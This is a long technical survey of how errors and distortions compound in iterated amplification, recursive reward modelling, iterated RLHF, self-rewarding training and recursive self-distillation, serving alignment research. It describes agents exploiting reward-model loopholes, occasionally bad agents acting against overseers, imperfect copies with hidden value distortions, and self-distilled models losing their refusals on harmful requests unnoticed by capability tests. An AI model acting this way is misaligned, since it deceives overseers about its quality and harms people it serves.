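With $b$ subquestions instead of two, the exponent becomes $1 + b + \dots + b^{n-1}$, which is also the number of people whose work the finished model does. With five subquestions and four rounds, $X$ has 156 chances to go wrong, so with a 1% chance of error at each, it would be right only 21% of the time. Splitting errors add to the total in the same way. If $H$ also mishandles 1% of questions, accuracy on $\sigma^{32}(x)$ drops from 73% to 54%.

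In the permutation puzzle, one wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong unless a second error happens to cancel it, because a shuffle never sends two items to the same place. A comparison of two transit designs tolerates more error, since a cost estimate that is 5% too high will often leave the choice unchanged. But judgements of this kind can be biased, and bias builds up faster than random error. If each level gives bus passengers 2% less weight than the level below, they lose a third of their weight after 20 levels. If the 2% errors went up or down at random, they would partly cancel, and the typical total error would be about 9%.

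The calculation counts levels of difficulty rather than rounds of training, and more rounds do not necessarily add to the damage. $X$ keeps training on easy questions while it learns harder ones, so it can correct an early copying error. Questions that depend on the corrected answer then get better subanswers. A splitting error is more persistent because $H$ teaches it again in every round.

### Voting over several copies

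The usual remedy for unreliable computation is to do everything three times and take the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3.$$

A 1% error becomes about 0.03%. If all 31 answers in the permutation tree came from such votes, accuracy at the top would rise from 73% to 99%.

Three copies of $X$ are unlikely to be independent. If they learned from the same team, they will share any wrong answer the team gave them, so the vote can remove copying errors but not splitting errors. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from mistakes all three copies share. The vote then lowers the rate only to about 0.51%, and accuracy at the top reaches 85%. Adding more voters cannot bring the rate below 0.5%. On questions that each copy gets wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to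 65%.

The step that counts the votes can also go wrong, a problem John von Neumann studied in computers built from unreliable parts. If the part that takes the majority of three inputs fails at least one time in six, its output is less reliable than the individual inputs, provided those are right more than half the time. In iterated amplification, $H$ or its imitator $H'$ counts the votes, and if they miscount 1% of the time, the final error rate can't fall much below 1%.

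Christiano has proposed a version of voting for AI agents, called reliability amplification. It has to handle agents that usually try to help but occasionally act against their overseers, and questions that have many good answers. Three agents discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of being bad, the chance that exactly one of the three is bad is about $3\varepsilon$. Picking a proposal blindly would choose the bad one a third of the time, which leaves the risk at $\varepsilon$, the same as with a single agent. Voting therefore lowers the risk only if the two good agents can recognise each other's proposals as good. If they do this well enough that the bad proposal wins only one time in ten, the risk falls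 to about $0.3\varepsilon$.

Voting among agents may not reduce the risk of a bad answer if the good agents cannot agree on which of the others' answers are acceptable. For example, if each agent picks at random from 100 possible answers, of which 99 are good, and the good agents cannot agree, no amount of voting will bring the risk of a bad answer below 1%. Plans that take many steps are harder still, because the group may adopt one agent's first step and then depend on that agent to know what comes next. Voting also relies on the agents having similar abilities, since a much more capable bad agent could win the argument.

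Christiano wanted to alternate this voting step with ordinary amplification. Combining ten decisions makes the risk of failure, $\varepsilon$, about ten times larger, while an ideal vote roughly squares the risk and multiplies the result by three. A full cycle therefore turns $\varepsilon$ into about $300\varepsilon^2$, which is lower only if $\varepsilon$ starts below about one in 300. A risk of 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. A risk of 1% rises to about 10%, falls back only to about 3%, and gets worse in the next cycle. The method must therefore start with a fairly reliable agent. Voting also reduces capability somewhat, because agents that must discuss each other's proposals have less time to think.

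In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a copy that turns destructive on one day in a million, and suggests that an ensemble could probably reduce this to one day in a billion. This applies to failures that happen by chance. If a particular message makes every copy fail, the ensemble fails too.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle in over a million moves without a mistake. MAKER used a separate language-model call for each move and kept sampling answers until one led by three votes. If each sample independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, and all wrong samples named the same move, this rule would choose wrongly about once in a million moves. Errors were not spread evenly, since a few moves needed far more votes than the rest, but they were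 independent enough for the voting to work.

Every move in this puzzle has a definite right answer, and MAKER does not distil its answers into a new model. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of a structure where checks between parts keep the error rate near zero even at great depth. The paper's mathematics covers parts that fail by giving no answer, a failure that other parts can detect and make up for. It does not cover general debate between language models, because their messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

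### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzles with known answers. For each puzzle, they wrote a program to use in place of $H$. The program split questions, combined the replies and used the data to look up the answers to certain primitive questions.

| Task | What $X$ learns to answer | Primitive questions | Queries to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
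| Permutation powering | Where an item lands after up to 63 shuffles | Where one shuffle sends an item | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined from earlier variables | A variable's definition, or one value of the function used | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | The function's value at one input | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | A random neighbour, or whether two points have a direct link | 24,000 |
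| Union find | The label of the group that contains a point | A random neighbour, whether two points connect, or a point's own label | 20,000 |

Iterated amplification solved all five tasks without being given the correct answers. It needed at most modestly more training steps than a model trained on those answers by ordinary supervised learning. It also used about twice as much computation per question, because the team had to produce the training data.

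Christiano and colleagues also tracked accuracy at each depth of the permutation task. $X$ was always less accurate than $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$, the team it was learning to imitate. The team was slightly less accurate at depth $d+1$ than $X$ was at depth $d$, because it needed several correct subanswers from $X$. These are the copying and inheritance losses from the calculation above, but they stayed small enough for $X$ to learn the task.

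The primitive questions are a large part of the explanation. The team needed no help from $X$ to compute two or three shuffles, so its accuracy on those questions quickly reached 100%. This gave $X$ perfect examples to learn from at the lowest level, and as $X$ got better at copying them, the examples one level up improved too. In the tree for $\sigma^{32}(x)$, the 31 learned answers depend on 32 lookups that cannot fail. If each lookup also had a 1% chance of being wrong, the earlier figure of 73% would fall to 53%. If the same lookups failed every time, more training would only reinforce the wrong answers in $X$.

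The program $H$ also made no errors in splitting questions, and its behaviour was simple enough for $H'$ to learn from at most 24,000 queries per task. When the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, $H$ returned a question mark instead of guessing, so some answers that would have been wrong were marked as unknown. Christiano and colleagues chose the training questions so that every subquestion would also come up often enough for $X$ to practise it.

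In the shortest-path task, $H$ could improve an answer by asking $X$ the same question it had just received. To find the first step from one point towards another, $H$ asked $X$ for that step, then got a second suggestion by either asking $X$ again or looking up a random neighbour. It checked that both suggestions were neighbours of the starting point, asked $X$ how far each was from the destination, and kept the closer one. The random neighbours introduced new possibilities and the lookups ruled out impossible ones, whereas repeating $X$'s reply would have preserved any mistake in it.

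Two more features of the training helped. The puzzles began with 8 items and grew towards 64, getting harder each time $X$ matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The team produced those answers, so the 85% measured agreement with the team, not correctness. Accuracy dropped after each increase in difficulty and then recovered. Supervised learning needed the same gradual increase. The copies of $X$ that helped $H$ also used weights averaged over roughly the last 1,000 batches, a technique called Polyak averaging, so a sudden change in $X$ affected its own training data only gradually. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable, and it did not noticeably slow learning.

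These results are good evidence that a model can learn from a target that changes as the model improves. They provide little evidence about errors in splitting up tasks, because the program made none. Christiano and colleagues also stated that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was an early test with real human judgement. An OpenAI team that included Christiano and Leike trained GPT-3, a language model, to summarise entire books. A program cut each book into an average of about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of ten to thirteen summaries, and repeated this until a single summary remained, usually at the third level above the passages. People wrote example summaries and chose the better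 of two attempts by the model, and a reward model learned from their choices. Each example or comparison took minutes, whereas reading a full book took over 12 hours.

The design is close to both iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, since summaries of the parts help people judge a summary of the whole. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues left out one step of the original proposal, which was to distil the whole tree into a model that goes straight from a book to its summary.

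Wu, Ouyang and colleagues tested their summarization model on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Scores for whole books were significantly lower than scores for any of the individual steps. The researchers attribute this to errors from every level accumulating in the final summary.

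Some of those errors came from the way the program split the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. Splitting the book can also lose a major theme, such as a slowly growing resentment, when the details that build it seem too minor to mention in any one passage.

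A small side experiment suggests how much this kind of error can matter. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues took 100 questions about books and films and checked whether the final summaries contained the answers. The ordinary summaries contained correct answers to 10. When the researchers gave the same model the question at every step of the tree, so that even the lowest steps could keep the relevant details, 29 of the final texts contained a correct answer.

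The people who supervised training could not catch most inherited errors. At the higher levels, they compared a new summary only with the model-written summaries that went into it, not with the book. If one of those summaries contained an invented marriage proposal, a new summary that repeated it would count as accurate. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the original text when the summaries seemed contradictory or confusing, and thought this might have kept some errors from accumulating. They chose the simpler design partly because their models could read only a limited amount of text at once.

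Labellers agreed with each other less often when they found the input summaries less coherent, so errors at one level can add noise to the reward at the next. This may be one reason training on the whole tree did no better than training on only the opening part of each book. The last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, even on the lowest-level tasks. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had no good explanation for the decline and could not rule out a programming error.

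Improvements also passed up the tree. Extra training on single passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up. This happened even though the model produced new kinds of summaries after each round of training, which gave the higher levels inputs unlike those they had trained on.

When each round of reinforcement learning started from the previous round's model, the model's writing became less varied from round toround. At one point it strongly favoured summaries that opened with somebody who "reflects". Wu, Ouyang and colleagues therefore began each round from their latest supervised model.

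### Imperfect copies of a person

In all these calculations, an error means a wrong answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more concerned about errors in copying a person's good intentions. He set out this objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), and Christiano replied point by point.

Yudkowsky found the method attractive mainly because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. Training a system to pass a test doesn't give the same assurance, because the system can pass while also doing something else. For example, a system asked to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes might write one that also manipulates the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An exact imitation of a person would write such a program only if the person would.

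But exact imitation is very hard. Yudkowsky argues that it would be easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for Shusaku's. Real imitations will therefore be inexact, and how much safety they lose depends on how they differ from the original. A copy of Christiano whose only difference is a slightly lower IQ would probably remain safe, but a copy that people merely cannot tell apart from a person could have any fault that people cannot detect.

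Yudkowsky calls an imperfect copy of a person a D-imitation, where $D$ is the amount of imperfection. The next round combines many D-imitations into a team and imitates the team imperfectly, which gives a DD-imitation. The method works only if the person's good intentions survive both steps and govern what the team does as a whole. If good people each operate one small part of a computer and nobody understands the program, their goodness doesn't influence what the program does.

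Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible but said that the proposal does not depend on it. Imperfect copies will "mess up all over the place" and be less competent, but the aim is to keep them from developing harmful goals, which Christiano thinks come from specific optimisation pressures. The plan is to start with weak agents that have no harmful goals, combine them in ways that introduce none, and repeat.

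Two further techniques are supposed to keep this true as the copies get stronger. In informed oversight, a more capable overseer sees enough of a weaker model's internal workings to recognise an action with a hidden purpose. The other technique is to search for situations in which the model would behave badly, or for proof that there are none. Christiano accepted that if either turned out to be impossible, the approach would very probably fail.

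The disagreement depends largely on what kind of distortion training produces. Further training and voting can reduce scattered mistakes, but if every copy has the same slight change in values, a vote among them will only confirm it. Christiano relies on the overseer to notice such a change. But the overseer is stronger than the model only because copies of an earlier model help it, and those copies may have the same distortion. Informed oversight therefore has to reveal something that the overseer's helpers may not classify as a fault.

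Christiano thought that experiments could settle part of the dispute, and proposed looking for simple tasks on which the two expected different results.

### Whether errors grow or fade

Leike and colleagues left open whether, in recursive reward modelling, mistakes by the assistant $A_{k-1}$ lead to larger mistakes by $A_k$ or the training process corrects itself. Self-correction might come, for example, from using several agents together or from training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them.

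A simple model separates the two cases. Let $e_k$ be the error of agent $A_k$, let $g$ be the factor by which errors grow or shrink from one agent to the next, and let $c$ be the new error that each step adds:

$$e_k = g\,e_{k-1} + c.$$

In the permutation puzzle, $g$ is about 2, because every answer depends on two others. If $c$ is 1%, the error grows from 1% to 3%, 7%, 15% and 31%, slightly more than the exact calculation gives. If $g$ is one half and $c$ is still 1%, the error never exceeds 2%, however many agents follow. In general, the error stays bounded when $g$ is below 1, and its limit is $c/(1-g)$.

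The proof by induction that Leike and colleagues suggested needs such a bound. The first step is to show that $A_1$, which people can judge without help, has an error of at most some acceptable amount $B$. The second is to show that whenever $A_{k-1}$ stays within $B$, so does $A_k$. Every later agent must then stay within $B$ too. $B$ has to be the same at every level. If $g$ is exactly 1, the total error grows without limit even if each agent is only one percentage point worse than the last. The argument also assumes that reward modelling produces aligned agents, but an agent can behave badly even with a correct reward if it has not learned to pursue that reward properly.

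*Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) measured growth of this kind inside a single chain of reasoning, and found that the test error of small fine-tuned language models could grow faster than in proportion to the number of steps. It estimates how strongly a small change at one step affects later steps, multiplies these effects along every path to the answer, and adds up the results. An error that grows by 10% at each step is about 17 times as large after 30 steps, while one that shrinks by 10% at each step falls to about 4% of its original size. Penalising this sensitivity during training made the measured effects much smaller, so developers have some control over $g$, at least within one model.

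*CycleDistill* (2025) describes a translation system that learns from its own translations over several rounds. Faulty training data in one round could lower its score by as much as 30 to 40 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference text. Later rounds compounded the damage and made recovery harder, but accurate data in a later round could largely repair it. People could recognise the damage in this system because they had reference translations.

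The induction argument also needs $g$ to stay below 1 for agents whose work people cannot check, but people can measure $g$ only between agents whose work they can check. The type of training may also affect how errors pass between rounds. A model that imitates a team makes the team's errors about as often as the team does. Reinforcement learning instead steers $A_k$ towards whatever the reward model overrates, so a mistake about one behaviour in a thousand can determine what the agent does.

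## Reward models retrained in each round

A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgements, and its scores are reliable only for behaviour similar to what people judged. Reinforcement learning then moves the agent towards whatever scores well, which may include behaviour that nobody has judged and that the reward model overrates. The learned score can then keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. The usual remedy is to collect fresh judgements of the agent's new behaviour, retrain the reward model and train the agent again. In recursive reward modelling, those judgements come partly from earlier agents, so it matters how much the remedy depends on an independent judge.

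### Frozen reward models and fresh feedback

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early failure in the table-tennis video game Pong. When the researchers collected all their feedback at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the agent's early play did not cover the situations it reached later.

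Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used nine Atari games to test the effect of freezing a reward model. Their agents never saw the game score. An annotator compared pairs of roughly 1.7-second clips, and the reward model learned to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. In most runs the annotator was a program that knew the true score. Normally, the reward model and the agent trained side by side, with up to 6,800 comparisons spread over the run. For the test, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

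The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained the normal way, even though a finished reward model should make the game easier to learn. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes in the reward model and the learned score climbed while the game score collapsed. The same reward model had just produced a successful agent, so success in one run did not show that the reward model was safe to optimise in another. During the first run, the annotator could correct the reward model in whatever situations the agent reached, but the second agent reached different situations with no annotator to correct the model.

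More feedback on the starting model's answers does not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the standard method fits the reward model to those answers, so the fit is wrong for every version of the agent after the first update. Even unlimited data from the starting model may not lead to the best agent. Correcting for the shift in behaviour gave better results without new labels, but such a correction can only make better use of existing judgements and cannot evaluate kinds of behaviour that no one has judged.

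Fresh feedback can correct a reward model that the agent has learned to exploit. Once a loophole shows up in clips of the agent's behavior, the annotator marks it down, and the next version of the reward model scores it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they stopped updating the reward model with new feedback.

The correction still comes late, because the agent has to misbehave before the annotator can object. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random, so the delay is easy to estimate. A batch of 100 comparisons contains 200 clips. If a new exploit appears in one clip in a thousand, the batch has an 18% chance of including it, and if it appears in one in a hundred, the chance is 87%. So the annotator will usually miss an exploit until the agent has started relying on it. Even with continual feedback, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the game score drop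 for a while as the learned score rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

A temporary drop does no harm in Atari, but an assistant cannot take back a disastrous email. Leike and colleagues therefore wanted people to judge some outcomes before they occur, for example by giving feedback on hypothetical situations. This requires a reward model that is accurate about states the agent has never visited, and they knew of no principled way to do this. They also thought that unfamiliar situations were a more serious problem for the reward model than for the agent. Further training can sometimes repair an agent, but only if the reward model it learns from is still sound.

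Continual updates can also be unstable for other reasons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that language models learned better when training alternated between updating the reward model and updating the language model than when it used no reward model. But earlier algorithms of this alternating kind improved for some number of batches and then collapsed. A small change to the rule for updating the language model prevented the collapse.

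### Four rounds of retraining

Developers of language models often retrain the reward model in separate rounds, a procedure called iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied how overoptimisation changes from one round to the next. They used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of 52,000 instructions for language models, and replaced the human judge with a fixed "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. The reward models under test had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy (the language model being trained) had 410 million. Because the gold model defined true quality, they could see exactly when the learned score diverged from it.

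Each round had three steps:

1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. A new reward model trained on these choices. It learned to give scores $R$ such that
$$P(y_0 \text{ beats } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)}},$$
where $x$ is the instruction and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the answers. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.
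3. The policy trained for 6,000 steps to earn a high score from the new reward model, with a very small penalty for moving away from its starting point.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. They measured how far the policy had moved from the base model using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in nats. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the base model kept a positive gold score even at that distance, and the gap between learned and gold scores had narrowed.

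How much the rounds helped depended on three design choices, including which feedback to keep. Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on a sample of the same size from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Keeping everything worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest data, so most of the benefit probably came from having four times as many comparisons by the fourth round, not from their variety. However, keeping everything makes the reward model take longer to train each round.

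The experiments also varied which reward function the policy optimised. It could be the newest reward model alone, the average score from all reward models so far, the lowest of those scores, or a single model made by averaging their parameters. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, none of the combinations clearly beat the newest model. With the 160-million-parameter models, optimising the average or the lowest score gave the largest improvements, and by the fourth round the results were close to those from keeping all the data. Combining reward models can therefore compensate for their individual errors, but only if each model is good enough.

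The last choice was whether to continue from the previous round's policy, restart from the base model, or start from a blend of the previous round's starting point and its final policy. Restarting was the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted improved in every round with feedback sampled the same way, so the feedback was not the obstacle. The continuing policies had lost variety in their answers, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a policy still produces. Blending gave steady improvement on average, especially with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

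Restarting each policy from the base model limits drift across rounds. The bad answers from earlier rounds stay in the training data, where the gold model's choices mark them as bad, but the new policy does not inherit the tendency to write them. However, each policy also starts without anything useful its predecessor learned, and it can improve only as much as one round of training allows. Wolf and colleagues accept that continuing to optimise the same policy might achieve more if it could avoid the early damage.

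For most methods, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after four. Average scores also captured only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores and found that, in every round, the two diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the base model.

More rounds will not necessarily remove the remaining faults. A reward model is at a fixed point if retraining it on the behaviour it produces yields the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees steady convergence to a single such point, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's behaviour only a little. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slightly different reward model can make a very different policy optimal. Some faults may also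 take more than four rounds to show any improvement. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) applied the recipe of pooled data and restarts to a model they had built to give better answers when it was biased. Early rounds amplified the bias, and only the fifth largely suppressed it, with some loss of quality.

The study's main result is encouraging because it shows that retraining can bring a reward model closer to its judge. However, the study used small models, and its judge in every round was the same gold model. That judge always applied the same standard, which no group of people does, and nothing the policy did could change it.

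### Models that supply their own reward

Human feedback is expensive, and some newer methods don't use it. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a general shift towards updating the reward model and the policy together, including methods in which a language model scores its own answers.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a mathematics model for matching the most common answer among its own 32 solutions to each problem. On two sets of training problems, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On a third, harder set, accuracy on separate test problems rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward jumped. By the end, the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Giving the same answer every time maximized the reward, which measured only agreement.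 Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved a guarantee for a related loop. The reward for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the logarithm of the probability that the current model $\pi_t$ gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

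In each round, the model writes $n$ pairs of replies, and training moves it towards the replies with higher rewards, with a penalty for departing from the current version. If $\lambda$ is the weight of this penalty and the round reaches its target exactly, the new probabilities are

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. If a model starts with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three possible answers, the leading answer rises to 66%, then 87%, then 98% over three rounds. The second answer falls from 30% to 24%, then 11%, then less than 2%, even if it is correct.

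Real training works from a limited sample and can miss its target. Fu and colleagues showed that one round can fail badly when the initial model spreads its probability over many replies. They measure this with

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_0^*(x)$ is the initial model's most likely reply. If that reply always has a probability of 50%, $\kappa_0$ is 2, and if it always has a probability of 1%, $\kappa_0$ is 100. In the hardest cases, the failure rate after one round is at least roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. After $T$ rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee is

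$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad B_T = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + s^{T-1}\sqrt{\kappa_0}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its most likely reply a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. On the right, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely reply and the second most likely. The minimum confidence, $c$, is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives its most likely reply to any prompt.

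The second term of $B_T$ reflects the influence of the initial model. Each round multiplies it by $s$, which is less than one, so it shrinks exponentially. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.04$ and $\kappa_0 = 16$, it is 4 after the first round, 0.9 after the second and 0.2 after the third. The first term, $1/\sqrt{c}$, stays at 5 regardless of the number of rounds, although a larger sample in each round lowers the whole bound. The first term can be large for long replies. If a model gives each word of a 100-word reply a probability of 95%, the whole reply has a probability of 0.6%, which puts $1/\sqrt{c}$ at 13 or more.

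Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor initial model, but their bound supports this less strongly than the exponential term suggests. Since $c$ is also a lower bound on the initial model's confidence, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The shrinking term is therefore never larger than the lasting one, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. The theorem also assumes that confidence stays above $c$ throughout training, which is part of the stability it is meant to explain.

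The guarantee also concerns the model's confidence, not whether its answers are correct. Fu and colleagues call $y_T^*$ the "optimal response", but they define it as the reply the model considers most likely, and they say that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. A model that gave one fixed reply to every prompt with complete confidence would satisfy the guarantee. Making a model more confident in its most likely answers will improve its accuracy if most of them are right, which may explain the early gains in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, but it also makes the errors permanent where those answers are wrong.

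Encouraging the model to keep trying other answers does not solve this either. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses training on a single problem where the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. A second force, of strength $c'$, pulls all answers towards equal probability. With ten possible answers, training almost always converges on whichever answer was most likely at the start if $c'$ is below 0.1. If $c'$ is above about 0.28, all ten answers end up equally likely. In between, the outcome depends on the size of the initial lead. The correct answer never overtakes a wrong answer that starts in the lead, whatever the value of $c'$, because a force that treats all answers alike does not change their order.

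A bonus for rare answers can keep the correct answer among a model's attempts, where another process could select it. Hwang and Hwang tested such a bonus on a small mathematics model. The model became more likely to include a correct answer among 32 attempts, but a single attempt was less likely to be right than after training without the bonus.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that models scoring themselves tend to over-reward their confident mistakes, and that the error compounds during training. Combining the rewards of several diverse models reduced this bias and brought performance to within 3.6% of that achieved by training on answers a program could check. The gain depends on the models making different mistakes.

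### When the helper comes out of the loop

In recursive reward modelling, let $J_k$ be the score that the user would give with help from agent $A_{k-1}$, let $R^*$ be the score the user would give with a full understanding of the outcome, and let $R_k$ be the reward model trained on the user's feedback. The total error then has two parts:

$$R_k - R^* = (R_k - J_k) + (J_k - R^*).$$

The term $R_k - J_k$ is the reward model's error in predicting the assisted user's judgments, and fresh feedback reduces it. The term $J_k - R^*$ is the assisted user's own error. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment this second term was zero by design, since the gold model was both the judge and the standard of quality. Their results therefore support retraining to correct the reward model's errors, but not the judge's.

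Suppose the fantasy novelist's plot summariser always misses one kind of contradiction. As the writing agent learns to avoid the other kinds, new feedback looks better each round, and the reward model predicts the user's verdicts more accurately. The overseers would see learned scores and judgements agree more closely, as Wolf and colleagues did, even if the novels still contained as many of the missed contradictions as before, or more.

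The design choices that worked best with a fixed judge may also work differently here. Keeping all the old feedback made sense for Wolf and colleagues because an early comparison was as trustworthy as a late one. In recursive reward modelling, users make early judgements with weaker helpers, so keeping those judgements may preserve mistakes that a better helper would catch. But the loop has the least chance to distort the earliest judgements, which users make without help.

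Restarting $A_k$ from a base model removes its bad habits but leaves the helper $A_{k-1}$, and any errors in its advice, unchanged. Restarting the helper too would remove its errors, but also the skill that made it useful. Leike and colleagues suggested that training all the agents together might make more sense in practice, and that the agents might share parameters or even be copies of one agent. Joint training would let the helper practise on the work it has to evaluate. But copies that share mistakes can't reliably catch them by checking each other, just as they can't by voting.

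The more the user defers to the helper, the closer the system is to a model that judges itself. Fu and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly, because a reward learned from human feedback is not the model's own log-probability, but convergence still does not guarantee correctness.

No experiment has tested how overoptimisation develops over several rounds when each round's judge depends on the previous round's agent. The book-summarising project of 2021 came close, because people judged new summaries by reading the model's earlier ones. But it had no gold standard for separating the reward model's errors from those of its misinformed judges. Wolf and colleagues' set-up could provide one. The gold model would compare long answers using only summaries written by the previous round's policy, and a second copy, not used in training, would score the full answers. Comparing the two copies'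 judgements would show whether the judge's error grows or shrinks between rounds, and whether restarting the policy still helps if the summariser is not restarted.

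## Experiments on models trained on their own outputs

In iterated amplification, each model is trained to produce unaided the answers that the previous model produced with extra help. Researchers have since run many rounds of similar training on language models with much less help, often one added sentence or nothing at all. These experiments leave out the human $H$, who would split up the questions, weigh the replies and perhaps notice that something had gone wrong. They therefore show what repeated training can do to a model when nobody judges the results, but not how well supervised amplification would work.

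### Models that gradually stop refusing

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained initially safe language models with recursive self-distillation, and the models became steadily less safe. In this method, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and some extra text, while the student sees only the question. Training moves the student's predictions for each token (a word or part of a word) towards the teacher's. The updated model then takes both roles in the next step.

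The training had two versions. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes an answer after reading the extra text, and the student learns to predict that answer without the extra text. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer, and the extra text follows as feedback. The teacher then predicts each token of the student's answer with the feedback in its context, and the student learns to match those predictions. In both versions, the loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions, summed over the tokens of the answer. Only the student's side receives updates, so training can't reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the extra text.

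The training questions were 20 harmful requests about weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm, including a few attempts to talk the model out of its rules. At the start, the two main models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, refused every request or gave a safe answer. The extra text was a fixed cue, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Adding either cue to a harmful request did not make the original models more likely to comply.

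Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested the trained models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that did not include the training questions. After off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. The owl cue brought Phi-4 to 89%. On-policy training raised compliance less, to 47–57% after "Excellent" and to 73% for Qwen3 after the owl cue. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", left the models about as safe as before or safer.

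This took surprisingly little training. The best-known result, Qwen3's 97%, came after 120 updates, or six passes through the 20 questions, with one question and one answer per update. The models kept their scores on school mathematics and following instructions, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the change.

The figures describe each model near its worst. The researchers picked the stage of training with the highest harmfulness on a separate set of test questions, after excluding models that produced too much broken text. With enough further training, the models stopped writing sensible answers. Compliance can also overstate harm, because a model can go along with a request without saying anything very dangerous. Scores on StrongREJECT, a second benchmark that measures how harmful the answers are, often rose much less.

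The researchers next replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user, played by the smaller model Qwen3 8B as either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person. In the on-policy version, the user praised each answer. In the off-policy version, it stated a preference beforehand, such as for clear explanations. The researchers instructed it to accept refusals and never ask for an exception, but Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. However, the on-policy user had to praise whatever the model wrote, including unsafe answers to which a human overseer could have objected.

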